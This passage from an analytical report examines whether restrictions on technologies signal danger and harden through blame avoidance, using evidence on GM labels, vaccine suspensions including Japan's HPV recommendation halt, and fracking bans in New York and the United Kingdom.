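This contradiction is weaker than it looks. With about 360 people per group in each country, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 standard deviations or larger, slightly above Böhmert's pooled estimates. Also, the tips described steps phone users could take themselves, while the text about stricter Swiss limits was closer to a ban because it described a government restricting the technology for everyone.

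### Labels on genetically modified food

Marco Costanigro and Jayson Lusk looked for the signaling effect in two studies published in 2014. In the first, people chose between apples. One group saw some apples labelled as containing GM material, and another saw some labelled as not containing it. A control group saw no mention of genetic modification, only of ripening with ethylene, a natural plant hormone that growers routinely use. In the second, people looked at a box of Cheerios with or without a small notice that the cereal was partly produced with genetic engineering. Neither study found a consistent difference in how worried people were about GM food afterwards.

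The studies had about 200 people per group, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 standard deviations or more. Detecting an effect as small as the one for mobile phones would have required 500 to 800 people per group. Costanigro and Lusk concluded that any signaling effect was probably too small for them to detect, and that a label required by law might send a stronger signal than one shown in a survey.

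Labels did affect what people would pay. Lusk reports that people would pay more than twice as much to avoid GM apples when labels read "contains" as when they read "does not contain". But the control group would pay about as much to avoid ethylene, which had caused no public controversy. Shoppers may distrust almost any unfamiliar process named on a label, whatever they think officials know about it.

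In July 2016 Vermont became the only American state to put mandatory GM labels into effect. A federal law replaced the state's rule within weeks, but companies had already printed the labels, and many stayed on packages for months. In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) compared 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the country. They concluded that the labels had reduced opposition to GM food by 19%, perhaps because labels give people a sense of control.

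| Survey | Opposition in Vermont (1 to 5) | Concern in the rest of the US (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016, after labels | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017, after labels | 3.72 | 3.19 |

The average scores support a more modest conclusion. Opposition in Vermont peaked a few months before the labels appeared, then fell sharply, and by March 2017 was back to roughly its 2014 level. Concern elsewhere was the same in March 2017 as in March 2014. Simply comparing the averages before and after the labels gives a fall of 0.28 points, or about 7%. The 19% figure comes from a version of the comparison that lets Vermont and the rest of the country follow separate trends, and opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels.

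The two groups also answered different questions. Vermonters said by telephone whether they supported or opposed GM food, while people elsewhere said online how worried they were that it would harm their health. This matters less than it seems, because Kolodinsky and Lusk compared changes over time and each group's question stayed the same. The signaling hypothesis is harder to test because the legislature passed the law in spring 2014, before the labels appeared. If the law's passage alarmed people, much of the increase in opposition could have come before the labels, and opposition would then have fallen from that higher level. Still, the data don't support the prediction that mandatory labels would turn shoppers against GM food.

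Evidence on whether GM labels reduce purchases is mixed. FoodIngredientsFirst's *Enforced labeling on genetically engineered foods could reduce consumer purchases* (2022) covers a Pennsylvania State University study of Vermont sales, which found that mandatory labels might hurt sales in the short term. Chicago Booth's *Why the New Federal GMO Food Labels Are Unlikely to Affect Sales* describes research on sales, especially of breakfast cereal, suggesting that the national labels are unlikely to have that effect. In *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection*, a 2021 experiment, even students who noticed the label and thought GM food was dangerous still chose it.

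Unlike a neutral label, a warning states outright that a product is harmful, so people have little to infer. Even warnings do not always raise perceived risk for long. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a review of studies on cigarette packs, found that perceived harm rose in 24 studies and fell over time in 10.

### When governments suspended a vaccine

Few studies have measured opinion before and after a government stopped people from using a product. One case they cover is the suspension of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine in March 2021. Seventeen EU countries had halted its use by March 16 after reports of rare blood clots. Two days later the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, said the benefits outweighed the risks, and most of these countries resumed using it.

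YouGov polls reported in *Perceived safety drops substantially in France, Germany, Spain and Italy* and, a month later, *Pfizer and Moderna vaccines seen as safe across all nations studied* show how the share of people who considered the vaccine safe changed.

| Country | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 33% | 23% | 23% |
| Germany | 43% | 32% | 34% |
| Italy | 54% | 36% | 48% |
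| Spain | 59% | 38% | 54% |
| Britain, which did not suspend it | 81% | 77% | 78% |

Confidence fell much further in the four countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine than in Britain, and a month later it had not recovered in France or Germany. Use of the vaccine also fell. *Perceived risk and vaccine hesitancy* (Deiana, 2022) found that after Italy's four-day halt, the AstraZeneca vaccination rate was 60% lower than its earlier trend implied.

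However, the suspensions and the news of the clots came at almost the same time. The March poll ran from March 12 to 18 (Philstar, 2021), so some people probably answered before their own country suspended the vaccine. News of a risk can also change beliefs where a vaccine stays in use. In Britain, 17% of people interviewed in the first week of April thought that the vaccine caused blood clots, compared with 31% of those interviewed after the British regulator announced a possible link, according to King's College London's *Covid-19 vaccines* (2021). Britons may also have trusted the vaccine more to begin with because Oxford University had helped to develop it.

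Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues (2022), in *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, used a survey of 35,390 people in 28 countries to try to isolate the effect of suspending AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine. The share who said they were unlikely to accept any Covid-19 vaccine rose by 6.8 percentage points more in countries that suspended AstraZeneca's than in those that did not. The comparison controls for news that reached every country equally, but not for heavier coverage or more reported cases in the countries that suspended the vaccine.

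Other studies found little effect on attitudes to vaccines in general. De Vries, Claassen and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions*, surveyed 2,628 people in the Netherlands before and after the country suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine. Overall willingness to be vaccinated did not change, although trust in the campaign fell slightly.

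The United States paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for ten days that April, also because of blood clots. *'Erring on the side of rare events'?*, an article on how regulators responded to the clots, reports that confidence in that vaccine fell from 52% to 37%. But *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) found no jump in reluctance to take any Covid-19 vaccine among 56,193 unvaccinated Americans. The share who were reluctant had been rising by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause. It rose by 0.4 points a day during the pause and then leveled off. Part of the earlier rise probably came from willing people getting vaccinated and leaving the group.

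Lifting a halt may reassure people as well. *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022) studied 696 people in and around Luxembourg. Willingness to be vaccinated was almost 50 percentage points higher just after the European Medicines Agency's statement than just before. This estimate rests mainly on the 128 people who answered closest to the statement, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 points.

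The nearest evidence on a lasting prohibition comes from California, which raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. *Evaluation of Risk Perception of Smoking*, a study of young adults before and after the change, found that smokers came to see smoking as riskier, while nonsmokers' views did not change. Fewer young adults smoked after the law, so the remaining smokers may have differed from those surveyed before it. People also already knew that smoking was dangerous, so they had little to learn from the law.

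### What would settle the question

A sudden halt after reports of injuries probably makes a product look more dangerous, at least for some weeks. Advice about precautions has at most a small effect on how risky people think a product is, and neutral labels have no clear effect. A decades-long moratorium on reactors or crops is not much like any of these. Few people decide for themselves whether to use a reactor, and many may not know that their state bans new ones.

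Almost no research has tested the last step of the argument, that greater worry leads to more support for the restriction. In one experiment that Böhmert reviews, people who read about ways to reduce their exposure to phone radiation were less willing to accept a mast near their homes than people who read a few short facts. This comes close to testing that step, but refusing a new mast nearby is not the same as wanting an existing ban to continue.

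Researchers could test the whole argument using the recent local moratoria on data centers in the United States. They could survey the same residents before and after votes in counties where a moratorium narrowly passed and in similar counties where it narrowly failed. Both groups would have followed much the same debate, so a difference that appeared only after the vote would probably come from the moratorium itself. They should ask how dangerous residents think data centers are and whether they would extend the moratorium, then ask again a year or two later.

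An experiment could separate the effect of a ban from that of the reason given for it. Researchers could recruit people who do not know that their country restricts GM crops and divide them into three groups. They would tell the first group only that the restriction exists, tell the second that the government adopted it to protect GM-free farming, and tell the third nothing. If the signaling hypothesis is right, perceived danger should rise most in the first group, because people given no reason may assume that officials found a hazard. If the effects are as small as those for mobile phones, each group would need about 800 people.

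## Whether officials are blamed more for lifting a restriction than for keeping it

An official who lifts a restriction risks being blamed if someone is hurt afterwards, even if the evidence favored lifting it, because journalists know who made the decision. If the official keeps the restriction, the people who would have benefited from lifting it may never know what they missed. Officials who want to avoid blame will keep some restrictions that do more harm than good.

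In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, the political scientist R. Kent Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters reacting more strongly to losses than to gains, which he called "negativity bias". Politicians respond by keeping awkward issues off the agenda, finding scapegoats, leaving the decision to someone else or joining whichever side is popular. An open-ended ban is easy to keep off the agenda because it continues by default.

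Applied to restrictions on technology, the argument has three premises:

1. Harm that follows lifting a restriction has identifiable victims and a named decision behind it, while harm from keeping the restriction is spread out and hard to trace.
2. The public therefore blames officials far more for visible harm than it credits them for benefits, and hardly blames them for keeping the restriction.
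3. Officials expect this and act on it.

If all three are true, officials will keep some restrictions whose lifting would do net good.

### When a self-protecting official refuses

Suppose lifting a restriction would do good in 95 cases out of 100 and cause visible harm in the other 5, and each benefit is as large as each harm. Society would be better off overall if the restriction were lifted. But an official who gets one point of credit for each benefit and 30 points of blame for each harm can expect 95 points of credit and 150 of blame, and so would keep the restriction.

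| Blame for a unit of harm, if a unit of benefit earns 1 point of credit | Official's expected score from lifting | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +90 | Lift |
| 10 | +45 | Lift |
| 19 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 30 | −55 | Refuse |

If lifting the restriction has a 5% chance of causing harm, the official refuses whenever blame outweighs credit by more than 19 to 1. If blame outweighs credit by 30 to 1, the official would lift the restriction only if harm occurred in fewer than 1 in 31 cases, or about 3%. Society would gain from lifting it as long as harm occurred in fewer than half of all cases.

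This example assumes that the official gets no blame for keeping the restriction. Suppose each unit of lost benefit brings *m* points of blame, because some of the people who miss out complain. Keeping the restriction then brings 95*m* points, and the official does better by lifting it if 95*m* is more than 55, or *m* is above about 0.58. That is only about a fiftieth of the blame for a unit of visible harm. The argument therefore holds only if officials escape almost all blame for keeping a restriction and face heavy blame for lifting one.

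### Evidence for the premises

The premise about visibility is the easiest to accept. When a vaccine works, nobody can say which children would otherwise have fallen ill. The harvests lost to the Swiss moratorium were just as hard to see.

Experiments suggest that people judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful failures to act. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) pooled 21 samples and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.14 to 0.77. At the average, a randomly chosen person judging a harmful action would be harsher than one judging a harmful omission about 62% of the time. The effect was stronger for blame than for people's own decisions. There were some signs that journals had favored positive results.

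A difference this size cannot be converted into a ratio of blame to credit, but it does not suggest anything like 30 to 1. If real officials face such a ratio, it is probably mostly because the public does not see the harm a restriction does.

Lee, Jensen and colleagues (2020) tested Weaver's claim about voters more directly in *Risky business?*, comparing changes in pensions and unemployment benefits with polls of support for the government, from 1946 to 2014 in Britain and from 1957 to 2014 in Denmark. Support generally fell after cuts and rose after expansions, except for Danish unemployment benefits. The gains and losses in support were about the same size. In years with both cuts and expansions, the expansions at least offset the loss of support from the cuts.

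If voters gave credit as strongly as they assigned blame, the official in the example would lift the restriction without hesitation. But pensioners notice a larger pension and know who paid it, while someone who avoids an illness doesn't know whom to credit. The study gives reason to doubt a general negativity bias in voting, but it is weaker evidence about benefits that voters cannot see.

Some evidence suggests that civil servants are held responsible more readily for failure than for success. In an experiment by Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan, elected officials who saw performance data became more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when the data showed poor performance, according to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*. This could make civil servants cautious, but the experiment did not test whether they then refused things they should have approved.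 The research note *On credit and blame* warns that policy scholars often invoke credit-seeking and blame avoidance as motives without understanding them well.

The premise that blame far outweighs credit is the weakest, because the best evidence from real voters points against it. The premise that officials act on expected blame is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for or against it, because officials rarely admit to it and an official who fears criticism may make the same choice as one who thinks the evidence about the technology is incomplete.

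### Japan stops recommending a vaccine

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes most cervical cancers. Japan began subsidizing vaccination against it in 2010 and soon reached 70–80% of the targeted girls, according to *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* (Ellingson, Vu and colleagues, 2026). In March 2013, a leading newspaper reported that a teenage girl had difficulty walking and doing math after her vaccination. Other newspapers followed, and a victims' group formed that month with the support of politicians, doctors and lawyers. The government still added the vaccine to the national routine program on April 1.

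On June 14, 2013, Japan's health ministry told local authorities to stop actively recommending the HPV vaccine. A World Health Organization committee had declared the vaccine safe the day before. In its notice on routine HPV vaccination (2013), the ministry explained that its advisers had seen persistent pain specifically after the vaccine and could not rule out a causal link. The suspension would apply "for the time being", until the ministry knew more about how often this happened and could inform the public properly. Mariko Momoi, who chaired the advisory panel, said they needed to gather that information immediately, according to *The HPV Vaccination in Japan* (Wilson, Paterson and Larson, 2014).

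Japan's health ministry expected to suspend its active recommendation of the HPV vaccine for about half a year, according to *Thoughts on cervical cancer vaccination* (2013), a statement for parents from Know VPD, a Japanese nonprofit that promotes vaccination. The suspension lasted until April 2022.

This was never a ban, because girls could still get the vaccine for free. But it fits the blame argument, because officials had to deliberately restore the recommendation and could avoid doing so by waiting.

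Japan's policy drastically reduced vaccination. Yagi, Ueda and colleagues (2020), in *Potential for cervical cancer incidence and death resulting from Japan's current policy*, estimated how many more women would develop cervical cancer or die of it over their lifetimes than if vaccination had continued at the rate for girls born in fiscal 1999.

| Fiscal year of birth | Received at least one dose | Extra cancers | Extra deaths |
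|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 68.9% | – | – |
| 2000 | 14.3% | 3,651 | 904 |
| 2001 | 1.6% | 4,566 | 1,130 |
| 2002 | 0.4% | 4,645 | 1,150 |
| 2003 | 0.2% | 4,657 | 1,153 |

Yagi and colleagues used a simple model and openly urged the government to resume the recommendation. They also cited a more detailed model by Simms and colleagues, which gave somewhat lower figures for each year of birth. It projected that the loss of vaccination between 2013 and 2019 would lead to 24,600 to 27,300 extra cancers and 5,000 to 5,700 extra deaths.

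The actual toll should be lower than either model implies, because many of these women have since been vaccinated. By March 2025, between 40% and more than 80% of women in the age groups offered catch-up doses had received at least one, according to a 2025 notice on HPV vaccination from a Japanese expert council. But the vaccine works best before a woman becomes sexually active, so late doses cannot prevent every case. *Can Catch-Up Vaccinations Fill the Void Left by Suspension of the Governmental Recommendation of HPV Vaccine in Japan?* reports that doctors have already found more infections with the two most dangerous types of HPV, and more abnormal cells, in 20- and 21-year-olds who missed the vaccine.

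Japan's suspension did not cause the whole fall in vaccine coverage. Denmark and Ireland had similar scares and kept their programs going, yet by 2016 coverage had dropped from around 95% to 47% in Denmark and from above 85% to 55% in Ireland. Many frightened Japanese parents would probably have refused the vaccine whatever the ministry did. But coverage in Japan fell further, to below 1%, and by 2024 it had recovered only to 39%, compared with 89% in Denmark and 73% in Ireland.

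### Why six months became almost nine years

The suspension nearly ended in December 2013, when the ministry's advisers concluded that the vaccine had not caused the girls' symptoms. They said the girls had a functional somatic syndrome, meaning real physical symptoms without an identifiable disease. Newspapers responded with headlines such as "Committee Says It's All in Their Head", the victims' group protested, and the ministry left the suspension in place. Ellingson and colleagues report that the same cycle repeated for years. A paper by researchers in the city of Nagoya, *No association between HPV vaccine and reported post-vaccination symptoms in Japanese young women*, also found no link.

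The suspension meets the test for hardening because it far outlasted its intended term and the panel's repeated reviews of the evidence gave no reason to continue it.

Fear of blame is a plausible explanation for why officials kept the restriction. In 2016, lawyers sued the HPV vaccine's manufacturers on behalf of 132 plaintiffs in four Japanese cities, and major media portrayed the plaintiffs as victims, according to *vaccine vexation*, from the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan. The number of projected deaths was about forty times the number of plaintiffs, but nobody could yet identify the women who would die.

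Better safety data could not have removed the risk of blame. Suppose one teenage girl in 20,000 develops lasting pain in a given month for reasons unrelated to vaccines. If a million girls are vaccinated, about 50 will develop such pain within a month of the injection by coincidence. So even if the vaccine is harmless, an official who restores the recommendation can expect some identifiable girls to appear to be its victims.

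The suspension also moved responsibility from the ministry to parents, one of the tactics Weaver describes. Know VPD told parents that, on an extreme reading, the government's position was that families could decide for themselves and that the government was not responsible if a daughter became more likely to get cervical cancer.

Still, there were other causes. *Overcoming HPV Vaccine Hesitancy in Japan* (Takahashi, Ichimiya and colleagues, 2025) lists concern about lawsuits alongside media coverage, campaigning by people who reported symptoms, and disagreement among doctors. Professional societies repeatedly asked the ministry to resume the recommendation, but many doctors who saw patients were reluctant to recommend the vaccine. Officials could cite that reluctance as a reason for caution even if they feared neither lawsuits nor blame.

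### When keeping a restriction brings blame

In September 2010, before the suspension, the political scientist Yosuke Tezuka told the ministry's vaccine panel in *Changes in Postwar Vaccination Policy* (2010) that an agency acting under uncertainty can err by acting when it should not or by failing to act when it should. It cannot guard fully against both mistakes, so it may face blame whatever it does.

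Tezuka also showed that agencies sometimes lean toward action. Child protection rules, for example, mainly guard against failing to rescue a child, whereas drug approval rules mainly guard against approving harmful drugs. Japanese vaccination policy also initially favored action. The 1948 law made vaccination compulsory and punished refusal because officials worried more about epidemics than about side effects.

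Lawsuits over vaccine injuries later made Japanese officials more cautious. In a review of Tezuka's book on postwar vaccination policy, Hirotsugu Oba (2013) observes that criticism tends to make government agencies timid rather than efficient. In *Japan's Political Hesitancy Created a Sad Summer Olympics*, Reich and Gordon (2021) studied 150 years of Japanese vaccination and similarly concluded that political leaders and health officials had become more hesitant about vaccines than the public.

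In the same history, delay was sometimes the riskier choice for officials. In the early 1960s, the press, social movements and organized political groups demanded polio vaccine, and the government imported it and quickly distributed it. Polio visibly paralyzed children, so people could also see the harm of not having the vaccine.

Delay was also harmful in 2021. By the end of April, just under 3% of people in Japan had received a dose of Covid-19 vaccine, compared with 43% in the United States, partly because Japanese regulators had required domestic trials. Infections reached record levels during the Tokyo Olympics that summer, and on September 3 Prime Minister Suga announced that he would resign. Reich and Gordon interpret his resignation as taking responsibility for the surge and for the games being held without spectators.

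The harm from a restriction can also become visible outside medicine. High fuel prices helped end the American offshore drilling ban in 2008, several states repealed their reactor bans after demand for electricity rose, and the British government briefly lifted its halt on fracking during the energy crisis of 2022.

The HPV suspension fits this pattern only loosely. Doctors tried to make officials fear blame for keeping it in place. In March 2019, a group led by Isamu Ishiwata asked the health minister to resume the HPV vaccine recommendation and warned that the government might one day be held responsible for failing to act (Ishiwata 2019). The group noted that about 3,000 Japanese women were dying of cervical cancer each year. The published estimates of future deaths had a similar purpose, since they quantified harm that nobody could yet see.

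But no sudden event forced the ministry to act. When it announced in November 2021 that it would resume the recommendation, it cited the evidence of safety and new support systems. The plaintiffs and their lawyers were still objecting that month, according to headlines in the trade publication Pharma Japan, so the ministry still risked blame for going ahead. The announcement came about ten weeks after Suga said he would resign. His resignation may have made officials more afraid of being slow with vaccines, though that is only a guess based on the timing.

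Visible harm from a restriction probably helps explain when officials lift it, especially where a shortage or price spike affects many voters at once. But the theory risks becoming impossible to disprove, because if a ban survives, one can say that officials feared blame for lifting it, and if it ends, that they had come to fear blame for keeping it. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure the pressure on each side before the decision, for instance by counting news stories about people harmed by the technology and people harmed by the restriction. They could then see whether restrictions end when the balance of pressure changes or when the evidence about safety changes.

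## Fracking in New York and the United Kingdom

New York temporarily halted fracking in 2008, and the United Kingdom in 2011. New York has since banned it by law, and the British government is trying to do the same. Several mechanisms worked together in both places. Pennsylvania shares New York's gas-bearing rock but let companies drill, which allows a comparison that isn't possible for most moratoria.

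Fracking, short for hydraulic fracturing, pumps water, sand and chemicals down a well at pressures high enough to crack rock and release trapped gas or oil. The US Environmental Protection Agency concluded in 2016 that spills, leaky wells and poorly treated wastewater sometimes contaminate drinking water, but it lacked the data to estimate how often. Trucks, engines and the wells themselves pollute the air, and the fluid can make underground faults slip and cause earthquakes. Leaked gas, which is mostly methane, warms the climate strongly, although burning gas instead of coal cuts carbon dioxide emissions.

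### New York's six-year review

In July 2008, Governor David Paterson told New York's environment department to update its 1992 study of gas drilling. The department would issue no permits for high-volume fracking until it had finished. This created a de facto moratorium that the department could end itself by completing the update.

The first draft, published in September 2009, drew more than 13,000 comments. In December 2010 Paterson vetoed a bill to suspend permits until the following May because it would also have stopped conventional drilling. He ordered more study instead, which kept the halt on high-volume fracking in place longer than the bill would have. A revised draft in 2011 would have protected the watersheds that supply New York City and Syracuse but opened to fracking about 85% of the state's part of the Marcellus Shale, a rock formation it shares with Pennsylvania.

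Andrew Cuomo, who had become governor that January, could have issued permits on that basis. In September 2012 his environment commissioner instead asked the state health department to review the plan, and the review took more than two years.

The health department announced its conclusions on December 17, 2014, six weeks after Cuomo won re-election. *A Public Health Review of High Volume Hydraulic Fracturing for Shale Gas Development* found signs of possible harm from polluted air and water, but the studies often had small samples or poor measures of exposure, and the review did not conclude that fracking was unsafe. The department accepted that nobody could guarantee absolute safety, but it recommended no fracking until there was enough evidence to determine "with confidence" that the overall risk was low enough to justify going ahead.

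As in reactor licensing, the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to proceed. Reactor developers have published rules to meet, but New York's health department never specified how low the risk had to be or what kind of study would show it, so a driller could not have known what to submit. In the department's defense, large-scale drilling in Pennsylvania was only about six years old, and some cancers take decades to appear.

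In June 2015 the environment department issued formal findings that prohibited high-volume fracking. By then the state had less to lose from a ban. New York's highest court had ruled in 2014 that towns could ban drilling, and local bans and state restrictions together put more than 60% of the shale off limits or in doubt. The benchmark US gas price had also fallen, from an average of almost $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to less than $3 in 2015.

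A later commissioner could still have reopened the findings if the evidence improved. The legislature removed that possibility by writing the ban into the 2020–21 state budget (Clukey, 2026, *Fracking backers eye reversing New York's 12-year-old ban*). The law had no end date and set no conditions for lifting the ban. Several years of new research on Pennsylvania had appeared since 2014, but the state did not repeat its health review before the vote.

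The law applied to wells that used at least 300,000 gallons of water, so it did not cover fracking with carbon dioxide instead. After a company asked landowners near the Pennsylvania border to lease their land for carbon dioxide fracking, the legislature banned that method too in 2024.

The ban faced two challenges in 2026. In April the Woodward family, who own the mineral rights under 164 acres in Delaware County, sued the state in federal court, arguing that the ban takes their property without compensation. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, promised to lift the ban (Adams, 2026, *Blakeman slams Hochul's energy rebates and vows to lift fracking ban*). Governor Kathy Hochul easily defeated him in November (Campbell, 2026, *Kathy Hochul re-elected New York governor, defeats Bruce Blakeman*). In the remarks that Clukey quotes, Hochul defended the ban without mentioning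 health, saying that it had "been in place for years" and that lifting it would set back renewable energy.

### What Pennsylvania gained and lost

Pennsylvania's gas output rose from about 0.2 trillion cubic feet in 2008 to more than 7 trillion in 2021, second only to Texas.

The best estimates of fracking's economic gains cover several shale regions, including Pennsylvania's. Alexander Bartik, Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Christopher Knittel compared counties above the most promising rock with other counties above the same shale formations, before and after fracking began. In a 2017 version of *The Local Economic and Welfare Consequences of Hydraulic Fracturing*, they found that fracking raised total income by 4.4–6.9% and employment by 3.6–5.4%.

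They also used changes in wages and house prices to estimate what fracking was worth to residents after subtracting noise, traffic, crime and other nuisances. The final paper, published in 2019, put the average at about $2,500 per household a year, with regional figures from roughly zero to more than $10,000. This method can count only the harms that residents know about, so if people do not realize that a well affects their health, house prices will not reflect it.

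*Valuation of Expectations*, a 2016 study by Andrew Boslett, Todd Guilfoos and Corey Lang, gives a more direct estimate of what New York's landowners lost. It compares property sales on both sides of the border with Pennsylvania before and after New York's moratorium. The New York properties most likely to see drilling lost 23% of their value because of the moratorium. Buyers there had apparently expected the income from gas to outweigh the nuisance, though these were the places with the most to gain.

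The strongest evidence of harm concerns newborns. *Hydraulic Fracturing and Infant Health* (2017), by Currie, Greenstone and Katherine Meckel, used records of more than 1.1 million Pennsylvania births from 2004 to 2013. It compared babies born near well sites with babies born farther away, before and after drilling, and also compared siblings. Babies whose mothers lived within 1 kilometer of an active well were 25% more likely to have a low birth weight (under 2.5 kilograms). If 7% of babies would otherwise have been that small, fracking would raise the share to almost 9%. The effect was weaker between 1 and 3 kilometers, and the researchers found none farther out.

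Evidence on cancer is less consistent. In 2022 Cassandra Clark and colleagues compared 405 Pennsylvania children who had leukemia with 2,080 who did not. The odds of leukemia were about twice as high for children whose home at birth had a well within 2 kilometers at any time from shortly before conception to a year before diagnosis. The plausible range ran from almost no increase to more than three and a half times the odds. In 2023 a University of Pittsburgh team working for the state found no link with leukemia, but it found that children living within a mile of a well were five to seven times as likely to develop lymphoma. Lymphoma is rare in children, so such estimates rest on few cases.

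Critics of New York's ban can argue that because the birth-weight effect disappears beyond 3 kilometers, it justifies keeping wells away from homes but not banning fracking statewide. New York also kept burning gas from Pennsylvania, so the ban moved some of the harm there. Defenders can reply that the state's 2011 draft would have allowed a well site 500 feet from a private water well, far closer than the distances at which researchers later found smaller babies. If New York had issued permits under that draft, it would probably have repeated some of Pennsylvania's mistakes.

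Politics explains New York's decision better than the evidence available in 2014. Three years earlier, state officials had been ready to open most of the shale to fracking on similar evidence. The main change was that they demanded more proof as opposition grew. Zephyr Teachout had campaigned against fracking and won about a third of the vote against Cuomo in the 2014 Democratic primary. Cuomo would probably also have faced more blame for contaminated water than for royalties that landowners never received. Cheap gas and the town bans help explain why the decision met so little resistance.

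The 2015 findings were a fresh decision on the merits, so the six-year review did not become a ban simply through neglect. The 2020 law is harder to defend by that standard, because the health department had recommended waiting for better science and the legislature made the ban permanent without asking whether the science had improved.

### England's earthquake limit

In April and May 2011 the energy company Cuadrilla caused tremors of magnitude 2.3 and 1.5 while fracking its Preese Hall well near Blackpool, in northwest England. The tremors led to a halt in British fracking that lasted until December 2012, when the government allowed it again under a "traffic light" system. A company that caused a tremor of magnitude 0.5 or more had to stop pumping for at least 18 hours.

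The magnitude scale is logarithmic. A tremor *d* magnitudes above another moves the ground about 10^*d* times as much at the same distance and releases about 10^(1.5*d*) times as much energy.

| Tremor or limit | Magnitude | Ground movement compared with 0.5 | Energy compared with 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English limit | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Preese Hall, May 2011 | 1.5 | 10 | 32 |
| Preese Hall, April 2011 | 2.3 | 63 | 500 |
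| Preston New Road, August 2019 | 2.9 | 250 | 4,000 |
| Limit in the Fox Creek area of Alberta, Canada | 4.0 | 3,200 | 180,000 |

People seldom feel a tremor below about magnitude 1.5, so the industry called the English limit unworkable. The limit was meant to give early warning, because a fault can keep slipping after pumping stops. This happened at Cuadrilla's next site, Preston New Road, where the magnitude 2.9 tremor came three days after the company last pumped fluid on August 23, 2019. People felt it across the area, and some reported minor damage to their homes. The tremor confirmed that it was sensible to stop pumping early, but also showed that this might not be enough to prevent larger tremors.

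On November 2, 2019, the UK government announced a moratorium on fracking in England, after the industry regulator concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how large fracking-induced tremors would be. In their manifesto for the general election six weeks later, the Conservatives promised not to support fracking "unless the science shows categorically that it can be done safely". Read literally, this standard was stricter than New York's, because scientific evidence can rarely show categorically that something is safe.

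The condition was also hard to meet in practice. Predicting tremors in English rock requires measurements from that rock, but companies had fracked only three shale wells in the whole country, and the moratorium stopped them from fracking more. New York could at least learn about health effects from Pennsylvania.

### Lifted and restored within five weeks

In September 2022, during an energy crisis, the new prime minister, Liz Truss, ended the moratorium. According to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2022), she claimed that gas could flow within six months, but her chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, had recently acknowledged that shale might need up to a decade to contribute enough to domestic supply. Shale gas was also unlikely to cut bills much, because international markets set the price.

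The British Geological Survey had just reviewed the science and reported that tremors were still difficult to forecast. Ministers responded that three wells were too few to learn from and that more drilling would supply the missing data. This argument from evidence starvation was reasonable, but ministers also lowered the standard, asking communities to accept what Friends of the Earth, in *Govt fracking plans would send shockwaves through local communities*, quoted as "a higher degree of risk and disturbance".

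Many Conservative members of Parliament had promised their constituents that they would keep the moratorium. On October 19 the opposition forced a vote on fracking, which the government won amid confusion over whether it was also a vote of confidence. Truss announced her resignation the next day. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium on October 26.

The English moratorium was a ministerial policy of refusing consent for fracking, not a law, so ministers could end or restore it without passing a bill. They ended it in September 2022 and restored it in October. Unlike an American rider, it has no veto point protecting it, and it has lasted since then because no government has wanted to lift it.

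### The law in late 2026

The Labour Party promised a permanent ban on fracking in its 2024 manifesto. In October 2025 Ed Miliband, then energy secretary, said fracking would "trash our climate commitments" and "not take a penny off bills", according to Drill or Drop's *Government to block new onshore oil and gas licences and ban fracking* (2025). The government introduced the Energy Independence Bill on November 4, 2026, and the bill had its second reading, the first main debate, in early December. The bill would remove the regulator's power to grant new petroleum exploration and production licenses, according to Full Fact (2026), a fact-checking charity.

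According to Holder's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026), the bill aims to "permanently block fracking". The government's 2025 plan is less direct. It would end new licenses but leave existing ones under the current moratorium. Only 10 of the 88 onshore licenses that the government offered in 2016 still exist, according to Drill or Drop's *Government ban on new onshore oil and gas licences* (2025). A future minister could apparently still lift the moratorium for sites with existing licenses without Parliament, but reviving the wider industry would take a new law.

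The moratorium also has a volume threshold. It applies only to operations that inject more than 1,000 cubic meters of fluid in one stage or 10,000 in total, whereas New York's threshold is about 1,100 for a whole well. Companies want to use smaller volumes at three English sites. In September 2026 the junior energy minister Martin McCluskey refused to ban lower-volume fracking, saying there was no clear evidence that it caused tremors people could feel, according to Drill or Drop's *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (2026). Alison Hume, a Labour member whose constituency includes one of the sites, told Parliament that there was strong evidence of similar risks. Monitoring at a single site could help settle this factual disagreement.

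Scottish ministers stopped granting consents in January 2015 while they gathered evidence, and in October 2017 they announced an "effective ban". The chemical company Ineos challenged it and lost in 2018, because the court found no legal ban to overturn, only a policy that ministers were still developing. In 2019 they finalized that policy of not supporting fracking. When Truss lifted the English moratorium, the Scottish energy secretary, Michael Matheson, said the change did not apply in Scotland and that his government did not intend to issue any licenses, Energy Voice reported. Scotland has kept fracking out for more than a decade without a statute against it. In Northern Ireland, a bill before the Assembly would ban licenses for all forms of onshore petroleum, according to the Department for the Economy's *Petroleum Exploration and Licensing (Repeal) Bill Explanatory and Financial Memorandum*.

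### Why England has no fracking industry

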